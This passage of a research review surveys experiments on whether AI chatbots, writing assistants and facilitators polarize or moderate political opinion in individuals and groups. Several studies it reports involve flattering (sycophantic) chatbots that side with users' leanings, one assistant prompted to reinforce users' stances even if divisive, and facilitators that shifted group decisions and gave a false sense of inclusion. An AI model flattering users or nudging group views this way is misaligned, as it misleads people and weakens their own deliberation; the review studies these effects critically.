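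However, the ordinary models in that study had no effect on political attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The shifts came from versions designed to be more agreeable or more disagreeable. Ordinary chatbots may have more influence in other settings. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. An unmodified chatbot behaved much like one instructed to supply confirming examples, and people who used the unmodified chatbot became more confident.

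Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that ordinary flattery polarizes. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much to invest. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted with a GPT model, and for others they went straight to their final choice.

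The chatbot flattered users, in that 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the user's initial leaning. But compared with no chat, the chats still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more flattering weakened this convergence but did not leave people further apart than no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% predicted that the chats would increase the gap.

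Conlon and Schwardmann think that slanted advice can still contain useful information, and that people who expect flattery discount it. This fits their finding that people who used AI less than once a week converged less. It also suggests that the result might fail when people don't notice the slant, because then they can't correct for it. According to a theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, people who underestimate how much an AI tilts its advice towards them will mistake agreement for information. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw flattering political chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

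Few of the 30 decisions involved a political dispute. The closest was rating an imaginary policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, and no party has a known position on such a policy. The experiment also measured the gap between two groups' averages, which can shrink while dispersion grows. Its results and those of DeliberationBench could therefore both be right.

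The experiments suggest that a chatbot designed to flatter can make users' political views more extreme, but that an ordinary one usually has little such effect. Sycophancy therefore remains a plausible but unproven explanation for the DeliberationBench result. Newer models don't appear to flatter more in general, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend when they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. But individual products can change. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservative ones.

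### Chatbots built to moderate opinion

If instructions can make a chatbot more polarizing, they should also be able to make it less so. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested this in two trials. In the first, 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Some then talked for up to six minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to move them towards 4 (keep support at its current level).

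This version reduced people's average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than a control chatbot did. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed from 1.86 to 1.58. The reduction in distance was still statistically significant a month later, in a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

The control chatbot, which Walter calls neutral, was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. Part of the 0.39-point difference could therefore reflect the control chatbot keeping people's views the same or making them more extreme. But the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group, so the moderating chatbot probably caused most of the difference. The unchanged gap is also modest evidence that a few minutes of validation need not widen a political divide.

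The second trial, with 838 people, was about immigration and compared the moderating chatbot with a human persuader, who could earn a $1 bonus for success, and with a plain list of the same arguments. Polarization fell by roughly 10% in all three groups, with no significant difference between them, so the arguments may matter more than the AI delivering them. This trial had no untreated group, and Walter had screened out everyone who started at the midpoint. Some of the remaining people would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway, so the true effects may be smaller.

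These trials show that a chatbot can bring people's opinions closer together when someone tells it to and decides what counts as the middle. They don't show that assistants do this by default, and DeliberationBench suggests that they may not. The same method could also move people towards any other point on the scale.

In the first trial, participants' opinions became more moderate and they reported understanding the other side better, but their feelings towards it did not improve. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) targeted affective polarization directly by having people talk to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. In one of its five studies, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot about the environment rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who chatted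 about cats and dogs.

Information seems to have mattered more than friendliness. Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The chatbot's answers also understated this, but by less, so talking to it made people's beliefs more accurate. Most of the warmth faded within a week.

### When these people meet

The main opinion measures in these experiments come from people who have talked only to a chatbot or, in one arm of Walter's second trial, to a stranger with a script of arguments. These measures give little idea of what happens when these people start talking to each other.

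Suppose two colleagues have each asked a chatbot whether illegal immigrants voted in large numbers in 2020. One was told "no", and the other got a softer answer about a lack of credible evidence. If both regard their chatbot as unbiased, they may argue about which answer is right, and each may leave more convinced that the other is unreasonable. Or they may compare the answers, see that they are nearly the same, and settle the matter. The ratings they gave at the end of their solo chats would be the same whether they later argued or agreed.

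The same uncertainty applies to the increase of 0.11 in DeliberationBench. Evidence from human discussion suggests that it could grow if people then talked freely with like-minded friends, and shrink or disappear if they talked to people with opposing views. Hewitt and colleagues compared people who had chatted with an AI with people who had deliberated with other citizens. Nobody in the experiment did both, so it can't show whether a later conversation would add to the chat's effect or undo it.

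A solo chat with an AI might also affect how people behave when they later talk with others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. A person who has just been told they were right may be harder to talk to, even if their opinion has not changed.

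Chatbots could also make conversations between members of opposing parties more likely. In another study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, participants talked about immigration with a chatbot that represented the other party, or about cats and dogs with an ordinary one. They then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to the partisan chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. Participants had to do what they chose, but the main outcome was their choice, not whether the conversation brought the two people closer together.

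## Experiments in which people use AI and then talk to each other

Very few researchers have recorded people's opinions after they use an AI and then again after they talk to each other. No published experiment appears to have checked whether AI text that passed a test on isolated readers polarized groups more than a control text.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with an experiment on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The experiment mainly tested whether a chatbot could prepare people to have a better discussion, but it also measured how extreme their opinions were at each stage.

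### Three ways to prepare for a discussion

Each participant considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, volunteer or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting local police use live facial recognition in public. Li and colleagues adopted these topics from Akbulut and colleagues' study of manipulation. Participants read a short factual briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes alone in one of three ways:

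- Some talked about their view with a chatbot based on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions were to help them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The instructions ruled out persuading people, praising or criticizing their position, and trying to make them less extreme.
- Some answered the same questions in writing, without AI.
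- Some watched an unrelated video.

Everyone rated the policy again. Each person then discussed it by text for ten minutes with two strangers who had spent the seven minutes the same way, and rated it a third time. The second rating works as a single-reader evaluation, and the third as an interaction-level evaluation of the same people.

A language model graded each message for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. On this main measure, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. In groups where nobody held an opposing view, the chatbot made almost no difference (0.04 standard deviations). Those groups also had poorer discussions overall and strayed off topic more often.

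### An effect that disappeared once people talked

Li and colleagues scored stance extremity from 0 to 3. An answer of 4, the midpoint of the scale, scored 0, and an answer of 1 or 7 scored 3.

Before the discussion, people who had written about their views were 0.13 points more extreme than those who had watched the video (p = 0.041). Chatbot users were 0.06 points more extreme than the video group, but this difference was not significant. After ten minutes of discussion, both differences were 0.01. An evaluator who tested people only before the discussion would have concluded that the writing exercise was polarizing.

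Subtracting the earlier difference from the later one gives a discussion-dependent effect of −0.12 for the writing exercise and −0.05 for the chatbot.

Li and colleagues suggest that people who reason alone mostly produce arguments for their own side. Participants who did the writing exercise also rated their understanding of the policy 0.30 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than the video group did. The exercise asked them what they didn't know, and 42% admitted a gap, compared with 22% of chatbot users. On average, the exercise seems to have made people more extreme about a policy they felt they understood less well.

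This evidence is weak. The researchers compared three conditions on six survey measures before the discussion, making 18 comparisons, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. About one of the 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the conditions had no effect. They also did not test whether the drop from 0.13 to 0.01 was statistically significant, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.13.

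How much people changed their minds is a clearer example of the same mistake. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points among chatbot users and 0.79 among people who watched the video. Before the discussion, the averages were 0.42 and 0.24, so an evaluator who measured only that stage would conclude that the chatbot had considerable influence. Chatbot users had changed their minds earlier and then moved less during the discussion. (The changes at each stage don't add up to the total because some people moved back.) Li and colleagues think the chatbot let people work through part of the discussion in advance.

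Some differences may have lasted or grown. On a seven-point scale, chatbot users reported 0.12 points more empathy with opponents than the video group before the discussion and 0.24 points more after it. Neither difference was significant.

### Like-minded groups became more extreme in every condition

Li and colleagues tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in every group, but couldn't for 88 groups because too many of the people they had recruited were on the same side. These like-minded groups could still include a neutral member. Their average extremity rose by 0.32 during the discussion, from 2.08 to 2.39 (the figures are rounded), about as much as if one person in three had moved a full point further from the midpoint and nobody else had moved. In the 303 mixed groups, extremity rose by only 0.04, which was not significant (p = 0.17).

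The results by condition show when the change happened:

| Change in stance extremity | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups, before discussion | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Like-minded groups, during discussion | +0.24 | +0.35 | +0.36 |
| Mixed groups, during discussion | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.09 |

The first row comes from subtracting the change during discussion from the change over the whole experiment.

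An evaluator who tested these people individually would have seen only the first row, where no change is larger than 0.10. The main increase came when they talked to each other. Panel conditioning is unlikely to explain this, since members of the video group had already answered the question twice before the discussion and their answers had hardly changed.

Testing people alone therefore made the writing exercise look polarizing, even though the effect disappeared once people talked to each other. It also failed to show that like-minded groups would become more extreme after discussion.

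The second error needs careful interpretation because the chatbot does not seem to have caused the increase. Like-minded groups became more extreme after all three activities, and the increase was smallest after the chatbot. The chatbot's discussion-dependent effect in like-minded groups is the increase during discussion after the chatbot minus the increase after the video (0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12), and it was not significant (p = 0.30). The difference between the chatbot and the writing exercise was not significant either (p = 0.45).

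An evaluator who compared the chatbot with the video before any discussion would have found no significant effect on extremity and passed the chatbot. The later results don't contradict that decision, but the evaluator would have missed the polarization that comes from like-minded people talking, with or without AI. A developer could reasonably ignore that polarization when measuring what a product adds, but it matters for predicting how people will feel about facial recognition next week.

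The table also suggests that discussion undid the effect of the solitary writing exercise only when group members disagreed. In mixed groups, writers became slightly less extreme during the discussion, while the video group became slightly more so. In like-minded groups, both became more extreme by almost the same amount. Writers in those groups had moved 0.08 points more than the video group before talking and 0.07 points more by the end. These differences are small, though, and Li and colleagues did not test this pattern.

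The distance between a group's two most extreme members shrank during discussion by an average of 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. These averages combine like-minded and mixed groups. As in the Colorado study, agreement within groups grew even though some groups were moving towards an extreme.

### How far to trust the like-minded result

Li and colleagues label their analysis of extremity in like-minded groups as post hoc. Unlike the Finnish researchers, they didn't randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups. Like-minded groups arose because opinion among the recruits was lopsided on two of the three topics. They made up 53% of the groups that discussed public broadcasting and 17% of those that discussed facial recognition, which implies that about three-quarters of all like-minded groups discussed broadcasting.

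That was an unusual topic, because Congress had already withdrawn the funding in 2025. People discussing a decision that has gone against them may react differently from people discussing an open question. The difference between like-minded and mixed groups was still 0.23 points after Li and colleagues adjusted for topic, initial opinion and demographics, and it matches many earlier studies of human discussion. The difference is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

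Much less is known about whether the chatbot made a difference. Each condition had only about 29 like-minded groups. A difference of −0.12 with a p-value of 0.30 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.35 to +0.11. The chatbot could have prevented nearly all of the 0.36-point increase that followed the video, or made it almost a third larger. Settling the question would take many more such groups.

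This chatbot was also unlikely to cause harm. Li and colleagues stress that they designed it to be neutral and that their results do not represent ordinary commercial models, which answer questions. Their chatbot mostly asked people about their own reasoning and told them to look up any facts they wanted, so it gave group members few new arguments to share with each other. A chatbot that gave each person a different set of balanced arguments would be a harder test.

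Everyone in a group had also prepared in the same way, so the experiment can't measure spillover, the effect AI output has on people who never saw it, through people who did. In an office or a family, only one person may have asked a chatbot about an issue. Li and colleagues suggest mixing conditions within groups next, hoping that one well-prepared member would improve the whole discussion. The same design could show whether one member who had used a slanted chatbot would make the discussion worse.

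### Chatbots that take sides

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. One version always disagreed with the student, one always agreed, and one offered an argument for each side.

Each student then discussed the same question by text with a person who secretly worked for the researchers. This person disagreed at first, used scripted arguments, and gradually worked towards a consensus.

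Immediately after the chatbot conversation, 59% of students who had talked to the disagreeing version had changed their position, compared with 33% for the agreeing version and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced versions was statistically significant. In their discussion, Song and colleagues describe these changes as happening during the later conversation with a person, but they measured them before it began. The study therefore doesn't show how human discussion altered the chatbot's effect on opinion. Measuring final positions would not have helped much, because each pair talked until they agreed.

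The study does show a possible effect on how people talk. Song and colleagues classified 502 of the students' replies to the human partner:

| Earlier chatbot | Replies that expressed agreement | Replies that expressed disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 49% | 12% |
| Balanced | 39% | 11% |
| Always disagreed | 31% | 14% |

Students who had used the agreeing chatbot agreed more often with someone who opposed their view. Those who had used the disagreeing chatbot gave more noncommittal replies and were not noticeably more argumentative. The overall pattern differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons).

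That p-value is probably too low. The test treated all 502 replies as independent, but they came from 83 people, about six each, and some people say "I agree" more than others. If replies from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample would be about half as large, and a rough recalculation gives p = 0.05 even before correction. The human partner also hosted the session while students shared their screens. Song and colleagues say the partner had no access to the chatbot conversations, but this arrangement makes it harder to rule out influence.

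If the effect is real, its consequences would depend on the group. A person who feels agreeable after talking to a flattering chatbot might get along better with an opponent. Among friends who already share a view, extra agreement could make everyone more extreme. Song and colleagues' experiment had only one-on-one conversations with an opponent, so it can't test this.

The chatbot students had used earlier also seemed to affect what they noticed about their human partner, who followed the same script with everyone. Among students who liked their partner, most who had used the disagreeing chatbot praised the partner's reasoning, while most who had used the agreeing or balanced chatbot praised the partner's personality.

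### Whether the conversation happens at all

An AI could also affect polarization by changing who talks to whom. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

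Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People assigned to the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot, but they spent no less time with others. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. These are self-reports about personal problems, so they are only indirect evidence about politics. But if a flattering chat about immigration also left people feeling that they had talked about it enough, some might skip a conversation with a friend who would have disagreed.

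Many people already avoid discussing politics with opponents. Lira Luttges and colleagues repeatedly asked 608 American partisans to choose between discussing immigration with a member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about their own death for varying lengths of time. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death. When the opponent was a chatbot, the figure was 5.06 minutes.

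Li and colleagues' groups were mostly mixed because the researchers arranged them that way. People who choose whom they talk to will probably discuss a chatbot's answer with people who agree with them, so the 88 like-minded groups may be a better guide to everyday conversation than the 303 mixed ones.

### Words and attention

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested whether people repeat an AI's language when they talk to each other. In the first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to be warm and empathetic with some people, and to be formal and follow company guidelines with others. Each person then had a face-to-face interview about the task, which lasted about five minutes. The interviewers didn't know which version the person had used.

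People who have just answered complaints will naturally use words such as "response" and "please", whichever chatbot they had. To account for this, Riedl and colleagues compared each person's speech with the words that person's own chatbot had used and with the words a randomly chosen user of the other version had seen. "Sorry", for example, appeared for 35 users of the empathetic version and three users of the formal one.

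On average, each utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other version (p = 0.0185), or about one extra word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues give a larger figure, roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but the averages don't support it. The effect is small, though it carried over from a text chat with a machine to a spoken conversation with a person.

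In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes solving a puzzle by video call. The puzzle used unfamiliar symbols, so teams had to agree on what to call them. A voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Some teams received useful hints and others misleading or irrelevant ones, in either a human or a robotic voice.

After the assistant used a term for one of the puzzle's central ideas, the share of mentions using that term rose by 6 percentage points overall. It rose by 15 points in teams with a helpful, human-sounding assistant and hardly changed in teams with an unhelpful, robotic one. But teams that received unhelpful messages became about 11 points more likely to use the assistant's words for minor objects, so they seem to have picked up incidental language even when the advice was of little use. In the survey afterwards, 77% of participants said they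 did not consider the assistant a team member.

Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This shift in topic may matter more for polarization than vocabulary does. Suppose an AI summary of a carbon tax presents eight arguments fairly but ends with the tax's effect on rural drivers. Readers' opinions might not change, and a rater might find nothing wrong, but a group discussing the summary could spend most of its time on rural drivers. Whether that divided the group would depend on who was in it and which arguments they did not discuss.

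The assistant may also have affected how united the teams felt. Riedl and colleagues used pronouns as a rough measure of cohesion. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with a helpful, human-sounding assistant and rare in teams with an unhelpful, human-sounding one. Teams with an unhelpful robotic assistant appeared the most cohesive, perhaps because they united against it. Each of these conditions had only five teams, so a couple of talkative or quarrelsome teams could have produced the pattern.

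Neither experiment measured opinions on a disputed issue, so the link to polarization is still a conjecture. The effects may also have little to do with AI. The assistant's messages were recorded, using a voice actor for the human-sounding version, and Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that a printed instruction sheet would probably have had similar effects.

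## Experiments with AI inside the discussion

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people finished using the chatbot before they met their group. Other researchers have put the AI into the conversation, where it drafts people's messages, summarizes what they have said or moderates the discussion. Most of these researchers measure effects on whole groups, so they can detect harms and benefits that a single-reader evaluation would miss.

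### Suggested messages and the choice of company

AI could divide people without changing anyone's opinion if it affects whom they choose to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested this with 557 people in the United States. In each of 60 online sessions, 6 to 15 people discussed a political statement on which they disagreed. Participants started in random chat groups of two to four. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could look at the other groups' conversations and then stay, join another group or start a new one.

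In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In the rest, GPT-4o suggested messages that they could send with one click, edit or ignore. Half of these sessions had "individual assistance", which fitted each suggestion to the writer's opinion. The instructions to GPT-4o called for "reinforcing their stance (even if it is divisive)". The other half had "relational assistance", which also took the rest of the group's views into account. These suggestions still expressed the writer's view, but acknowledged other people's points or looked for common ground.

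Relational assistance led to more mixed groups. Huq and colleagues measured stance assortativity, a correlation that shows how much people group with others who share their opinion. It is 1 if everyone is with people of the same opinion and 0 if people mix at random. Assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 with relational assistance but stayed level or rose slightly without AI (p = 0.004 for the difference). Individual assistance made no significant difference (p = 0.61).

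The individual suggestions look harmless by that measure but not by a second one, the distance between the groups' average opinions. This distance grew during the sessions even without AI, and it grew significantly more with individual assistance (p = 0.004). People tended to gather in one large group while a few others drifted away.

An invented example shows how groups can move apart without any rise in assortativity. Four people support a policy, at +2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and four oppose it, at −2:

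| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 supporters, 1 opponent | 4 supporters, 2 opponents |
| Group 2 | 1 supporter, 3 opponents | 2 opponents |
| Stance assortativity | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Distance between group averages | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Two opponents have gone off to talk to each other. Assortativity hardly changes because the large group still contains many pairs who disagree.

Participants could update their stated opinions during the session but did so in only 6.4% of cases, so nearly all of the recorded change was in who talked to whom. Nobody had to answer the opinion question again at the end, so small shifts could have gone unrecorded. The sorting could still matter later, since like-minded groups often become more extreme when they talk freely, but twelve minutes of conversation is too short to show that.

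Huq and colleagues used software to score the tone of the messages. Relational assistance made messages clearly more positive, but conversations with individual assistance did not differ significantly in tone from those without AI. A tone filter would therefore have passed individual assistance, the version that pushed groups apart. A human rater might have objected to suggestions that refused to compromise, but the experiment had no such raters.

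The AI's influence also depended on how much people relied on it. AI suggestions made up 45% of messages with individual assistance and 37% with relational assistance, and people sent 96% of these suggestions unedited. The heaviest users also sent the most messages, so a few people could shape a group's tone with text the AI had written.

Other writing tools have had mixed effects. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which 680 Americans held discussions in groups of five, some with AI tools that suggested comments or gave feedback on drafts. Some tools increased participation and the volume of comments, but people thought the content was worse. The quality of human conversation also fell after AI was used in a thread. A rater who scored only the AI-written comments would have missed this decline.

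Most commercial writing assistants are probably not instructed to be divisive, so the result for individual assistance is a warning about one design. It is encouraging that groups with relational assistance ended up more mixed than groups without any AI.

### Facilitators that change a decision

An AI can also change what a group decides without changing how much its members agree. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this from two studies with 879 participants, who worked in groups of three to divide money among charities.

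In each round, members privately proposed how to split money among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately gave their final split. The decisions affected how the researchers distributed $7,200 of real money, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the result. The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, gave each group one round without AI and two with different AI facilitators. One facilitator summarized the discussion, while the other looked for problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and tried to correct them.

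Parisi and colleagues scored agreement from 0 to 100. During discussion, it rose by an average of 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarizing facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting facilitator. The differences between these increases were not significant. But the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing facilitator. The larger gap is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would get in an equal split.

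The agreement score could not have shown this because it measures how closely members match one another, whatever they agree on. If three people without AI all give the charity 35% and three people with AI all give it 29.5%, both groups score 100. The actual results were close to this, since at least half of the rounds without AI ended in complete agreement.

Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the shift either, because they averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. Each group discussed a given charity only once, so nobody could know what the same group would have decided without the facilitator. The shift is visible only in a comparison of the final splits of many groups.

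In the transcripts, facilitators often restated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. This may explain the effect, because the restatements may have made those proposals seem more legitimate or given the group a number to start from. Each restatement could be accurate and polite, so a single reader would have no reason to mark it as harmful. In a like-minded political group, a facilitator that kept returning to the most extreme proposal might pull everyone towards it. The charity task can't show whether that happens, because participants did not belong to opposing camps.

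The size of the shift is uncertain. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they compared final splits, not the change from each person's first proposal. Some groups may have liked the charity less from the start. A test that treated members of the same group as independent would also overstate the evidence. But the agreement score's weakness follows from how the score is calculated, so it would remain even if this shift were due to chance.

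Participants preferred the rounds with AI, and many said this was because the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. But the transcripts show that how often members spoke was about as uneven with AI as without it, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages of their own when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". They warn that developers who train models on people's preferences could reward facilitators that only feel effective.

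They also report that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that participants preferred having one. Trust does not appear in the survey questions they list, and when participants rated each round separately, they felt no more heard with AI than without it.

### Summaries of a discussion

Several social media companies show AI summaries beside a thread. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues tested such summaries in two preregistered experiments on simulated platforms (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, 2026). People who saw the summaries wrote better comments, and the summaries did not systematically increase toxicity or negative emotion. But people also engaged less with the conversation, and their wording became more like the summary's.

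It is hard to say whether that similarity would increase or reduce polarization. Under persuasive-arguments theory, sharing one balanced summary should limit polarization. But if the summary leaves out one side's best argument, people who follow it closely may never raise that argument. The omission could matter more in a small thread, where nobody else is likely to raise it either.

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 144 people that compared written summaries of a thread with figures for the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed. The percentages made people conform more to the majority, as social comparison theory would predict. The written summaries made polarized threads look balanced.

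Both effects are difficult for a rater to catch. An accurate statement that 80% of commenters support a policy may still push readers towards the majority. If most commenters on one thread are liberal and most on another are conservative, accurate percentages could push the two audiences in opposite directions. A rater who saw a balanced summary of a hostile thread would probably rate it highly for fairness unless they also read the thread.

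### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment in this field, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), had more hopeful results. It tested a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a divided group to endorse. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

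Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system treated these predictions as votes. Participants ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised versions for them to rank.

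Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time over one written by a person with training and a cash incentive to write well. More importantly for polarization, groups became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. In a group of five that splits three to two, the figure is 20 points, and if one person changes sides to make it four to one, it rises to 60.

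Agreement rose by an average of about 8 points, roughly as much as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change.

This comparison suggests that the mediated process did more than expose people to other views, but it does not show that the process needed an AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore come from a good compromise statement, which the AI wrote in seconds and the human mediators in several minutes.

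As groups became less divided, they also showed a form of group polarization, as in Colorado. Majorities grew in 29–32% of rounds and minorities in 20–26%, and on average people's ratings moved towards the side that already had more support.

The comparison across groups is more reassuring here than in Colorado, where the two cities moved further apart. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not move at all. But these groups drew on a broad mix of people, so the result doesn't show how the system would affect separate groups of liberals and conservatives.

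People in the minority made up 29% of group members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. Opinions still moved towards the majority, so an evaluator could not have predicted the direction of the change by checking whether the statements treated both sides fairly.

### Objections to seeking agreement

Later critics questioned the system's aim more than its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections from 2025. Volpe argued that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the Communications of the ACM website, accepts the statistical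 findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

The last objection is important because the participants never spoke to each other. In a follow-up article, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the developers Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that people may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them, but may also miss the chance to build trust and empathy. A group could agree on a policy and then struggle to put it into practice because its members still distrust each other.

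The follow-up also considers much larger groups. A statement that a thousand people can accept might be too bland to be useful, and it would be hard to check whether it rested on opinions the AI had invented. The article proposes dividing people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and combining the results in stages so that people can inspect every step, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

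Newer projects bring mediation closer to ordinary conversation. *Beyond Moderation* describes an online platform where an AI writes consensus statements for participants to vote on as their discussion develops. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) makes AI agents members of the network. In its preliminary results, networks that mixed people and AI ended with the least polarization and the most agreement between neighbours. The effect may depend on how the agents are prompted, since prompt wording seemed to change the outcome in networks made up only of AI.

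### Adding the arguments a group has missed

An AI could instead introduce disagreement. Under persuasive-arguments theory, a group should be less likely to polarize if the AI supplies arguments the group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first part of this idea, whether an AI can supply the missing arguments, in two preregistered experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain.

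Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. Two, five and eight minutes into the discussion, their ArgumentBot compared the conversation with the list, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

The bot modestly broadened the discussion. In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. These counts exclude the bot's own messages. In the second experiment, groups mentioned 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when it appeared as an "AI moderator". The difference between the two moderator labels was not significant. The bot had no clear effect when it appeared as an ordinary participant.

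Picking missing arguments at random should in principle counteract polarization. Suppose the list has 20 arguments on each side, and a like-minded group has mentioned ten in favour and four against. Of the 26 arguments it has missed, 16 are against, so the bot has a 62% chance of picking an opposing one. That chance rises as the discussion becomes more one-sided.

Whether this changes opinions is still unknown, because Vuk and colleagues recorded people's positions only before the discussion. They also chose a topic on which many people were open to new ideas. Edwards and Smith's work suggests that reminding committed opponents of abortion of the other side's arguments might prompt them to think of rebuttals.

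In the second experiment, participants felt that they had less opportunity to take part, and in most versions they thought the discussion was less representative. Yet the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly members contributed. Parisi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people felt more included, although participation was no more equal. In both cases, an evaluator could not have learned how evenly people contributed by asking them how the discussion felt.

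More information does not always lead to a better decision. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 414 people whose groups had to choose the best of three candidates from information spread among the members, much as in Stasser and Titus's work. Some groups had an AI that helped the whole group, some had AI help for each member, and some had no AI. Groups with individual help knew less about the best candidate's strengths, but they were better at using what they knew to choose correctly.

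A small Dutch experiment compared using AI to find common ground with using it to add missing views. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students in four groups discuss two climate policies, compulsory energy improvements for homeowners and more offshore wind power. For one policy, an AI summarized the conversation and suggested a compromise. For the other, it used a national survey of more than 12,000 people to identify a type of person whose views were missing, then presented evidence for that person's objections.

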